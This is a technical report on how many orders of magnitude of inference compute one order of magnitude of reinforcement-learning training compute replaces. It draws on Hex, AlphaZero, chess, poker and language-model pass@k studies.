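# The exchange rate between reinforcement learning training compute and inference-time compute

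## What the exchange rate measures

An AI system can often reach the same level of performance if its developer trains it for longer or if its user lets it compute for longer on each problem. The exchange rate between the two is the factor by which the compute per problem can fall, with no loss of performance, when the developer multiplies the training compute by ten. Compute here means arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training here means reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes attempts at a task and an algorithm adjusts the model according to how well they score. Inference means running the trained model.

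The two best-known measurements disagree. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found that in the board game Hex, ten times more training compute replaces about 15 times more search compute during play. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, inferred from OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, that 10,000 times more RL compute improves performance only as much as 100 times more inference compute. Comparing the two results requires a common unit and attention to what Jones and Ord each counted.

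### Reinforcement learning on a language model

A language model is a neural network with N parameters (adjustable numbers) that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Pretraining on a large body of text comes first. RL then runs a loop:

1. The training system draws a batch of prompts, for instance mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The current model writes several complete attempts at each prompt. Each attempt is a rollout, made up of a chain of thought (the reasoning text before the answer) and the answer itself.
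3. A reward function scores every rollout. In mathematics it can be as simple as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. An optimiser shifts the parameters so that the better rollouts become more probable and the worse ones less so. The updated model then writes the next batch.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses batches of 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 768 rollouts, with up to 12,288 tokens of thinking in each rollout. Its starting algorithm resembles GRPO, a common method that compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, every weight is zero, so the model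 learns nothing from the group even though it used its full share of generation compute.

Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, while RL has to keep generating new text as the model changes. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that every update changes the model, so earlier rollouts came from a different model. People therefore describe RL as mostly generation, but whether that is true depends on what one counts.

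By the standard approximations, running a network with N parameters forward over one token takes about 2N FLOP, and the backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters, takes about 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, and generating D tokens takes about 2ND. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds the two for RL, counting 2N per token to generate a rollout and 6N to train on it. Generation is then a quarter of the 8N total.

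Generation accounts for most of the training FLOP when many rollouts never reach the update. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports the compute used in a run on a model with 8.19 billion parameters, in which the trainer dropped every group of rollouts with identical rewards. Generation took 89% of the FLOP. By the formulas above, the model must have processed about 24 tokens during generation for each token it learned from.

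Generation dominates more often when compute is measured in time. A model writes its tokens one after another, and memory speed limits this process more than arithmetic speed does. Epoch AI, a research institute, assumes in its cost estimates that RL uses 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, against 15–35% for pretraining. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which the rollout phase takes from roughly 70% to over 90% of each training step, although their own tests, on shorter answers, gave 49% and 58%. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when responses were limited to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 or higher.

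The choice between FLOP and chip-hours makes little difference to an exchange rate. If one is a fixed multiple of the other, switching units shifts the curve along a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. A multiple that changes during training can distort the slope. Meta, for example, plots the RL gains of its model Muse Spark against training steps. If a model's answers lengthen during training, later steps use more compute than early ones, and a curve plotted against steps overstates the return on compute.

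### Ways to spend more on one problem

The oldest way to use compute at inference time is tree search, in which a game-playing program looks ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. The size of the search is the number of positions, or nodes, it examines. AlphaZero, the self-taught game player that Jones reimplemented for Hex, runs its network at every node, so the compute for a move grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

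A language model can attempt a problem repeatedly, and drawing k independent samples takes about k times as much compute as drawing one. How much this improves the final answer depends on how reliably a correct sample can be selected. The measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, equals the success rate when selection is perfect, and a test suite or proof checker comes close to that. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) point out in *Trading off compute in training and inference* that extra samples eventually stop helping when selection is fallible and only a few candidates can be put forward.

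The third way is a longer chain of thought. At 2N FLOP per token, a chain ten times as long takes about ten times as much compute, and in practice somewhat more, because the model must process each new token against a longer preceding text. Experimenters can force a model to reason for longer. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) did this by appending "Wait," to the model's output.

For a language model with N parameters, the inference compute for one problem is roughly 2N times the tokens per attempt times the number of attempts. By this formula, a token takes the same compute whether it extends the reasoning in one attempt or is part of a new attempt, but the two may not be equally useful. The exchange rate therefore depends on how the inference compute is used.

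### The equal-performance curve and its slope

Many combinations of training and inference compute will reach the same score, say 50% on some benchmark. An equal-performance curve joins these combinations on a plot with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, both logarithmic. It slopes downwards because a better-trained model needs less inference compute to reach the same score. Jones drew such curves for Hex, each joining agents of equal Elo (a rating on which the gap between two players predicts how often each wins). *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* drew them for a 32-billion-parameter language model, but used pretraining compute instead of RL compute.

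The exchange rate is the steepness of this curve. To get it, start from a regularity that turns up again and again: over a middle range, performance is log-linear in compute, meaning that each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, fitted RL runs on chess puzzles this way, and Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it built its RL system to sustain log-linear gains over thousands of steps. Ord finds the same shape in o1's gains from inference. Write T for RL training compute, I for inference compute on one problem and P for performance:

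$$P = a\log_{10}T + b\log_{10}I + c$$

Here a is the number of points that ten times more training adds, and b the number that ten times more inference adds. Now raise T by one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Performance goes up by a. To bring it back to where it was, cut I by ρ orders of magnitude, which costs bρ points. Setting the two equal gives

$$b\rho = a, \qquad \rho = \frac{a}{b}$$

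Multiplying training compute T by k reduces the inference compute I needed for the same performance by a factor of $k^{\rho}$, so one order of magnitude of training compute replaces ρ orders of magnitude of inference compute. On logarithmic axes, the equal-performance curve is a straight line with slope −ρ.

| ρ | 10 times more training replaces | 100 times more training replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Ord's reading of o1) | about 3 times the inference | 10 times |
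| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1.18 (Jones, Hex) | 15 times | 225 times |
| 1.5 | about 32 times | 1,000 times |

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters for 1,000 RL steps of 768 rollouts, each 10,000 tokens long. At 8N FLOP per token, this takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In use, the model also reasons for 10,000 tokens per problem, which takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and it scores 50%. Suppose a is 10 points and b is 20, so ρ is 0.5. With ten times as much RL compute, the model would score 60% at the same reasoning length, or still score 50% with only about 3,200 tokens. The original model could also reach 60% by reasoning for about 32,000 tokens.

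Suppose instead that b were 8.5 points and a were still 10. Then ρ would be 1.18, and the tenfold training run would allow a fifteenfold cut in reasoning, even though the RL had not changed. **A low ρ can mean that the gains from training are small or that the gains from inference are large.** Anyone who uses the o1 figure to judge RL alone has to show which of these explains it.

Villalobos and Atkinson also use the term "exchange rate", but the direction of their ratio depends on which kind of compute is being saved. They say the rate is usually somewhat below 1 in both directions, since saving one order of magnitude of either kind tends to require adding more than one of the other. In this report, ρ is always orders of magnitude of inference compute divided by orders of magnitude of training compute. Adding 1.5 orders of inference compute to save one of training compute therefore gives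 a ρ of 1.5, while adding two orders of training compute to save one of inference compute gives a ρ of 0.5.

### How far one value of ρ reaches

The line cannot stay straight indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) observes that such plots look fairly straight between about 20% and 80% and bend into an S-curve outside that range. Where the lines bend, a and b are the slopes at a particular point, and ρ is their ratio there. Near the ceiling both slopes approach zero, so their ratio is no longer meaningful.

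It seems that a fitted line can't be trusted very far beyond its data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found its extrapolations highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but more erratic in coding and planning. A doubling is only 0.3 orders of magnitude, so a rate meant to apply across four orders of magnitude needs measurements over that whole range.

Inference compute also has a minimum, because a search needs at least one node and sampling needs at least one sample. Jones's trade-off stops at a single-node search, beyond which more training saves no inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson expect most techniques to allow trades of one or two orders of magnitude in each direction. They think much larger trades may be possible where checking an answer takes little compute.

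Another weakness of the formula is that it adds the two contributions, which assumes that extra thinking helps a lightly trained model as much as a heavily trained one. This is doubtful for language models. According to Ord, the first round of RL also enabled the model to make productive use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. If so, b grows with T, and extra RL is worth more to a user who lets the model reason at length than to one who wants a quick answer. The formula also cannot be applied to a model with no RL, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A ρ of 0.5 measured between one RL run and a longer one therefore does not imply that the raw pretrained model would catch up by thinking for long enough.

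### What T and I leave out

T is RL compute, which has often been a small fraction of a language model's total training compute. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Ten times as much RL would have raised total training compute by only about a third. The choice of denominator can therefore change the exchange rate greatly. Ord supposes, for illustration, that the tenfold RL increase from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining figure, and that the gain was worth about a threefold increase in inference compute. ρ is then about 0.5 per order of magnitude of RL compute, but about 13 per order of magnitude of total training compute. AlphaZero has no pretraining, so the two denominators are the same in Hex.

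The exchange rate also depends on pretraining. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, models that had seen more pretraining data gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The slope a and any ρ computed from it are therefore specific to the base model.

I is the compute for one problem, not for all the problems a model will ever meet. As *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) puts the difference, training compute spreads over all queries while inference compute is a fresh cost on each. In the invented case above, the 1,000-step RL run costs as much as about three million queries, so a trade that is foolish for a laboratory experiment may be a bargain for a popular product. ρ gives the terms of the trade and is silent on how many queries will come. (Some authors mean less still by "one inference": the figure of 3 × 10¹¹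 FLOP that Villalobos and Atkinson give for GPT-3 is the cost of a single token.)

Finally, a developer can use more RL compute by training the same network for longer or by training a larger one. Only the larger network increases the compute needed per token at inference, because both training and inference compute depend on the parameter count N. If the developer triples N and keeps the rollouts the same, both T and the compute per token triple, so the user saves compute only if the larger model needs less than a third as many tokens. Khatri and colleagues distinguish these cases by holding the model fixed within each curve, and they report separately that a larger model reached higher performance. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) instead considers pretraining, with network size, training tokens and number of samples in a single compute budget, and finds that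 small networks trained for unusually long perform best. Jones varied the depth and width of his networks along with the length of training and took the best agents at each level of compute. His rate therefore includes the higher inference compute of larger networks, unlike a rate measured from one network's RL run.

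## Training against tree search in board games

Jones measured his rate with AlphaZero, a program that searches during both training and play. In training, the network learns from the moves that the search selects. A longer training run therefore stores the results of more searches in the network, which is why more training can replace search during play.

### How AlphaZero stores search in a network

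DeepMind developed the method for Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game from its rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. Both programs use a single network with parameters θ. Given a position s, the network outputs a probability for every move, written **p**, and an estimate v of how the game will end:

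$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

A program could simply play the move with the highest probability. AlphaZero instead runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through repeated passes called simulations. Each simulation has three steps:

1. From the current position, the program follows moves down the tree, always taking the one with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far behind that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N counts how often earlier simulations tried it.
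2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the program runs the network on it once, which gives new move probabilities and a new value.
3. The program adds one to N for every move along the path and updates the averages Q.

The bonus directs the first simulations towards moves that the network rates highly. It shrinks as N grows, so the search drops a move if the positions that follow it turn out badly. At the end, the program converts the visit counts into new move probabilities **π**. Moves chosen using **π** are usually much stronger than those chosen using the network's own **p**.

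AlphaZero plays both sides of each game this way. It records **π** at every position and the final result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An optimiser then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The next games use the updated network, so the search starts from better guesses and finds better moves for the network to learn from. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games in its first three-day run, with 1,600 simulations for every move.

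Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed much the same loop, and their experiments on 9×9 Hex give the most direct evidence that a network can learn to match a search. They started with a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move without a network, then trained a network to imitate it on four successive batches of 100,000 positions. Playing without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. One pass through the network replaced 10,000 simulations, but producing the training data took about 400,000 searches, or four billion simulations.

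Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one, whereas an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% against the same opponent. These are gains of about 600 and 40 Elo points. If every doubling were worth 40 points, the unguided search would need more than 14 doublings to catch up, though extrapolating that far is unreliable. The guided search also ran at half the speed of the unguided one. Later in training, networks playing without search comfortably beat players from earlier rounds that used search.

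Nearly all of AlphaZero's training compute goes into search. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) count about 2,000 forward passes for each backward pass in their AlphaZero runs, and they leave the optimisation steps out of their compute totals. Trading training compute for inference compute in AlphaZero therefore means doing less search in advance, over many positions, and more search on the current position during play.

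### Jones's measurements in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. A researcher can make the game harder by enlarging the board. Jones mainly wanted to study whether results on small boards predict results on large ones. He added the experiment on the trade-off between training and search at Jared Kaplan's suggestion.

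Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale of compute. Both training and the main evaluation used a 64-node search for every move. In the evaluation, each snapshot played 1,024 games against every other snapshot for its board size, for a total of about 700 million games.

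Elo ratings from such a tournament measure only the differences between players, so the scale needs an anchor. Jones used MoHex, a Hex program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set its rating to zero, so every weaker player has a negative rating. His best agents matched MoHex on every board.

For each board size, Jones took the best rating achieved at each level of training compute. The curve is flat at the level of random play, then climbs, then flattens at perfect play. Parallel straight lines fit the climbs well, with a slope of about 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training compute. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Because the ratings might depend on which agents were in the tournament, Jones also rated every snapshot against a single top agent. This gave noisier results and a slope of 600, so the slope is probably uncertain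 by about a fifth.

At 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, doubling compute adds 150 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 70%. Jones gives a rule of thumb of two thirds and notes that this matches a toy game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute and the highest number wins. The match is not exact because, as Neumann and Gros point out, a two-thirds win rate corresponds to only 400 Elo per tenfold increase, which is less than the Hex data show.

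To measure the trade-off, Jones took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and had them play again with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. Each snapshot's rating followed an S-curve as its search grew. He drew his equal-performance curves through the combinations that used the least training and test compute. These curves were roughly straight on logarithmic axes, and their slope gives the ρ of 1.18. For a network of fixed size, an agent that needs a 225-node search to reach a given rating could therefore reach it with a single node, the smallest search possible, after 100 times more training.

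This measurement covers a fairly narrow range. Increasing search from 1 to 512 nodes is a change of 2.7 orders of magnitude, and at a ρ of 1.18 it replaces about 2.3 orders of magnitude of training compute, or a factor of about 200. The models were also tiny. A network with 500,000 parameters was enough for perfect 9×9 play, and one consumer graphics card could train an agent to that level in a little under three hours.

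Dividing 500 by 1.18 gives a gain of about 425 Elo for ten times more search, which is probably an overestimate. Jones raised training compute partly by enlarging the network, and with the search fixed at 64 nodes, a larger network also uses more compute per move. Some of the 500 Elo therefore came from extra inference compute, which would have to be subtracted to estimate the gain from training alone. The rate of 1.18 doesn't need this correction because it already includes the larger networks' compute per move.

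### Why the rate comes out near one

Jones had expected test-time compute to be worth much less than training compute, and was surprised that one substituted so easily for the other. His explanation is that a search at test time only needs to optimise for one position, while training must optimise for the whole distribution of positions that might arise.

This accounts well for the difference in absolute amounts. A 64-node search with the 500,000-parameter network takes about 3 × 10⁷ FLOP, while his fitted curve puts perfect 9×9 play at around 10¹⁶ FLOP of training. But the explanation doesn't by itself give a slope. To get one, suppose training amounts to searching M typical positions in advance with s nodes each, and storing the results. Training compute is then proportional to M × s. Storing searches ten times as large takes ten times as much training compute and saves a search ten times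 as large during play, so ρ is exactly 1.

Real training could do better than this because each round of search starts from a network already trained on the results of the last round, so gains compound. It could also do worse, because a network of limited size can't store everything. The measured rate of 1.18 is consistent with compounding mattering slightly more than limited network size in Hex, but this sketch is too simple to establish that.

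Some positions also come up much more often than others. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) ranked positions by how often they arose while AlphaZero trained on Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game where players also rotate parts of the board. The frequency of the nth most common position was roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between 0.8 and 1.0. In Connect Four, the network's value estimates were most accurate for the most common positions and got worse as positions became rarer, even though the rare ones are easier for a conventional solver.

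This is a reason to expect diminishing returns to training. If α is 1, the positions ranked 1,000 to 10,000 by frequency come up about as often in total as those ranked 10,000 to 100,000, so each equal gain in coverage requires ten times as many positions as the last. Search avoids this problem because it uses all its compute on the position on the board, however rare that position is.

### Where the rate stops being constant

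Villalobos and Atkinson replicated and extended the Hex experiment for Epoch AI using Jones's code and data. They modelled the rating as the sum of two S-curves:

$$\text{Elo} = E + \sigma_1(\log C) + \sigma_2(\log M)$$

Here C is training compute, M is the number of search nodes and E is a constant. The fit includes only agents trained under one rule for scaling up the network, so that a change in M is not confused with a change in that rule. The exchange rate is the ratio of the two slopes, so it stays constant only while both curves are close to straight.

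| Range of play on 9×9 Hex | Training compute | Inference compute it replaces | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, single fitted rate | 1 order | 1.18 orders | 1.18 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low performance | 1 order | a little over 1.6 orders | about 1.6 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high performance | 1.6 orders | 1.1 orders | about 0.7 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, perfect play | none | none | undefined |

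Villalobos and Atkinson report the range of training and inference compute that each equal-performance curve spans, so their values of ρ are averages along a curve. The decline occurs because, near the top, the training curve has flattened while the search curve is still rising, which makes a given amount of search harder to replace with training. In their data, scaling up the network alone did not raise performance above about −500 Elo, and going further required more search nodes. At perfect play, only one combination of training and inference compute minimizes both.

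An agent rated −500 beats a perfect player in about one game in twenty. By the fitted lines in Jones's paper, random play on the 9×9 board is rated about −1,900 Elo, so going from random play to −500 takes roughly 2.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. The exchange rate can fairly be called "near-constant" over that range, for searches of 1 to 512 nodes. At a rate of 1.6, however, 100 times as much training compute would reduce the search needed by a factor of about 1,600, compared with 225 at a rate of 1.18. The two analyses treat network size differently, which may explain some of the gap.

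Training a smaller network for longer also shifts compute from play to training. When Villalobos and Atkinson combined this with varying the number of search nodes in Hex, the range of possible trades was close to the sum of the two separate ranges. They regard this as a special case and expect most pairs of techniques to overlap more.

### Connect Four, Pentago and games where larger networks play worse

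The slope of 500 Elo is not a general property of AlphaZero. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago with a fixed search of 300 simulations, and found that playing strength grew as training compute to the power 0.55 in both games. That is 220 Elo per order of magnitude, less than half the Hex figure. They couldn't explain the difference, but suggested it might come from the games themselves or from network design, since they varied only network width, while Jones also varied depth.

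A low training slope is weak evidence about ρ without a search slope measured under the same conditions, because many things that lower the gain from training also lower the gain from search. Silver and colleagues note, for example, that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess. Random move choices also compress it, and Neumann and Gros had to include some randomness in their evaluation matches to prevent identical games. This compression cancels out when one slope is divided by the other. If ten times more search added 425 Elo in Connect Four, the upper estimate from Hex, ρ would be about 0.5, the same as Ord's reading of o1, but it would be careless to infer this from a search slope measured in a different game.

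Neumann and Gros ran one experiment on inference compute. They gave fully trained Connect Four agents of different sizes the same compute per move, so the largest networks got up to 100 times fewer simulations than the smallest. Ratings rose with network size until the trend broke for the largest networks. With more compute per move, the trend tended to continue to larger sizes. Over much of the range, then, a large network with a small search beat a small network with a large search. They suggest that this may be related to the trade-off in Hex. We can't estimate ρ from this experiment because it held inference compute fixed and put no limit on training compute.

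The scaling law that Neumann and Gros found implies that the original AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero networks were too small for the compute used to train them, possibly by a factor of up to 100. They warn that the law may not carry over to Go and chess, and they note that smaller networks run faster, which is an advantage under a time limit. A developer who chooses a smaller network for that reason is trading training compute for inference compute.

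In some games, spending training compute on a larger network can make play worse. Neumann and Gros found that ratings in Checkers and Oware, a mancala game, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play does not explain the decline.

In these games, many lines of play converge on a fairly small set of endings, so endgame positions are unusually common in the training data. The larger networks became more accurate on those positions but less accurate on early positions that mattered more. Where this happens, spending extra training compute on a larger network would increase the amount of search an agent needs to play as well as it did with the smaller one.

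### Go and chess programs without their search

Testing a finished program with its search switched off shows how much the search contributes. Silver and colleagues did this with the final version of AlphaGo Zero, which they had trained for 40 days. With five seconds of search per move it reached 5,185 Elo. The same network without search, always playing its most probable move, reached 3,055.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison in chess. They tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, with 400 simulations per move and with no search, using only the network's move probabilities. Elo scales differ between Go and chess, so only the gains within each row of the table are meaningful.

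| Program | No search | With search | Amount of search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations | 566 |

Going from one network evaluation to about 400 is an increase of 2.6 orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in search added roughly 220 to 270 Elo in chess. The Go figure depends on an estimate of the number of simulations. During its first training run, AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, which would be 20,000 in five seconds. The final network was twice as deep and presumably slower, so 10,000 is a more cautious guess. Either number gives around 500 Elo per tenfold increase.

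These comparisons measure only the return on search. An exchange rate also depends on how much further training would have improved the network. If the Hex slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training held for Go, the searchless network would have needed over four orders of magnitude more training to gain 2,130 points. The real requirement could be much larger, since Neumann and Gros observe that AlphaGo Zero's published learning curves flatten late in training.

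Another comparison from the same tournament comes closer to a trade of training for search. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, searched on 176 graphics processors and had a rating of 3,144. The final AlphaGo Zero network came within 90 points of it without any search. Better training had replaced almost all of the earlier program's search, but the training method and network design had also changed, so the gain can't be credited to compute alone.

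Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, while searching 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero's trained network apparently made up for searching almost 900 times fewer positions, but the saving in compute was much smaller, if there was one, because evaluating a position with a deep network takes far more arithmetic than the hand-built formula Stockfish used at the time.

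### Training chess networks to play without search

AlphaZero's network learns mainly to guide a search, so it may not be the best network for playing without one. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks specifically to play without search. They used Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in positions from ten million human games, allowing 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken 8,864 days on a single processor. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the evaluations. Like AlphaZero's training, this stores search results in a network, but it uses supervised learning rather than RL.

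Ruoss and colleagues' largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against bots on the same site was only 2,299, and in the researchers' own tournament it finished about 410 points below the Stockfish search that had produced its training data. Doubling the network from 136 to 270 million parameters had added only 40 points. The researchers conclude that perfect distillation of the search remains out of reach and that scale alone may not close the gap. Part of the gap is unrelated to search, because the model sees only the current position and can't recognise draws by repetition without a workaround.

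In these results, the exchange rate also depends on the test. On chess puzzles, the 270-million-parameter model found the full solution 95.4% of the time, practically the same as the 95.6% of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. In tournament games, the model was about 170 Elo weaker. Training had therefore replaced the entire 400-simulation search as measured by puzzles, but only part of it as measured by games. One plausible reason is that a game requires dozens of good moves in a row, and occasional blunders do a lot of damage.

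Searchless networks have continued to improve. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a Leela network trained through self-play with search, as grandmaster-strength from its move probabilities alone. The paper's own match is weak evidence for this, since BT4's 5–0 win came against one human rated above 2,100, well below grandmaster level. The strongest engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives computer-chess ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela in April 2026. These ratings aren't comparable with the searchless transformer's 2,895, which comes from blitz games against people.

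An average exchange rate can also hide large differences between positions. In one computer tournament game, Leela saved a lost position by building a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent cannot break through. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that Stockfish still evaluated the position as clearly winning for Leela's opponent after searching 11 billion nodes, and continued to do so for over 100 moves. Leela was also searching, but with a network that its developers credit with recognising such patterns. In that position, Stockfish's much larger search did not make up for what Leela had learned in training. In other positions, a short search finds a forced win that a network misses.

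### Poker

Poker adds hidden cards, so a program has to plan for all the hands its opponents might hold. Noam Brown, who built the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold 'em and later worked on o1, has often argued for the value of inference compute. In Imbue's interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), he said that extra computation at inference time could bring huge gains, and cited poker and Go as games where researchers had achieved them.

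In the notes to a later interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the hosts write that one unit of test-time compute is worth 1,000 to 10,000 times more in model size. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Hex result, though it sounds far more favourable to inference. An exchange rate compares a multiplication of training compute with a multiplication of inference compute, and the notes give only the equivalent increase in model size. If model size stands in for training compute and a program used 1,000 times more inference compute to get that benefit, ρ would be between 0.75 and 1, not far from Hex. If it used only ten times more, ρ would be between 0.25 and 0.33. Without the inference factor, the figure doesn't show whether poker and Hex agree.

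Brown added in 2023 that the methods for poker and Go had always been fairly specific to their domains. The same is true of Hex. AlphaZero can search because the rules of the game determine exactly which position follows each move and who has won at the end. Few of the problems people give to language models have such rules.

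## Training against repeated sampling

A language model can use repeated sampling in place of AlphaZero's tree search when a test suite or an answer key identifies the correct attempts. RL raises the chance that any one sample is correct, so it can reduce the number of samples needed.

### Samples replaced on a single problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so with a perfect verifier

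$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If RL raises p from 0.05 to 0.40, the untrained model needs about ten samples to match one sample from the trained model, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is 0.40. In general, one attempt with success probability p′ is worth m attempts with success probability p, where

$$m = \frac{\log(1-p')}{\log(1-p)}$$

This multiplier stays the same however many attempts the trained model makes, so three of its samples perform as well as thirty from the untrained model. As long as the answers have not become longer, RL has cut the inference compute needed to reach any given level of performance on this problem by a factor of ten.

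*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right after it, when it always chose the most probable next token. With random sampling, the model before RL solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so more samples could have replaced RL on each problem. Short RL runs in this study mainly improved answer formatting, so some of the samples that RL made unnecessary may have failed only on format.

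The untrained model's average success rate per sample was 23.5%. If every problem had that rate, the formula would give a pass@8 of 0.88, but the measured value was 0.78. Some problems were much harder than average and needed many more samples.

### Why the gain can reverse across a benchmark

Because problems differ, RL can greatly improve benchmark results with one sample per problem but worsen them with a thousand. Suppose p, the probability that a single sample is correct, is 0.1 for half the problems in a benchmark and 0.001 for the rest, and RL raises p to 0.9 for the first half but lowers it to 0 for the second.

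| Samples per problem | Solved before RL | Solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 33% | 50% |
| 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 55% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 82% | 50% |

With one sample each, the trained model is far ahead, and the untrained model needs about 20 samples to match it. The two perform equally well at about 33 samples each. Beyond that, the untrained model does better, and the trained model can't catch up however many samples it takes.

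Pass@1 is the average of p over the benchmark, so large gains on fairly easy problems can dominate it. At large k, the easy problems are solved with or without those gains, so changes in pass@k come mainly from problems with p near 1/k, where a small absolute change in p can determine whether a correct answer turns up at all. In this example, a drop in p from 0.001 to 0 lowers pass@1 by 0.05 percentage points and pass@1024 by 32 points.

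### The dispute over coverage

Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025) looked for this crossing in openly available models. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after RL. The mathematics models were mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the untrained models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative questions, the untrained version of a 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

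Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, also fell during training. In one experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. RL had made the outputs less varied, but that was only part of the cause. When Yue and colleagues raised the sampling randomness to restore variety, the trained model still had lower coverage than the base model.

Yue and colleagues also compared one attempt after RL with 256 attempts before it. The single attempt scored 42.6 to 43.9 points lower across the six RL algorithms they tried. RL therefore let a single attempt capture only a small part of what repeated sampling could find, and the choice of algorithm made little difference. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, produced a 7-billion-parameter model that beat its base model at every number of samples tested.

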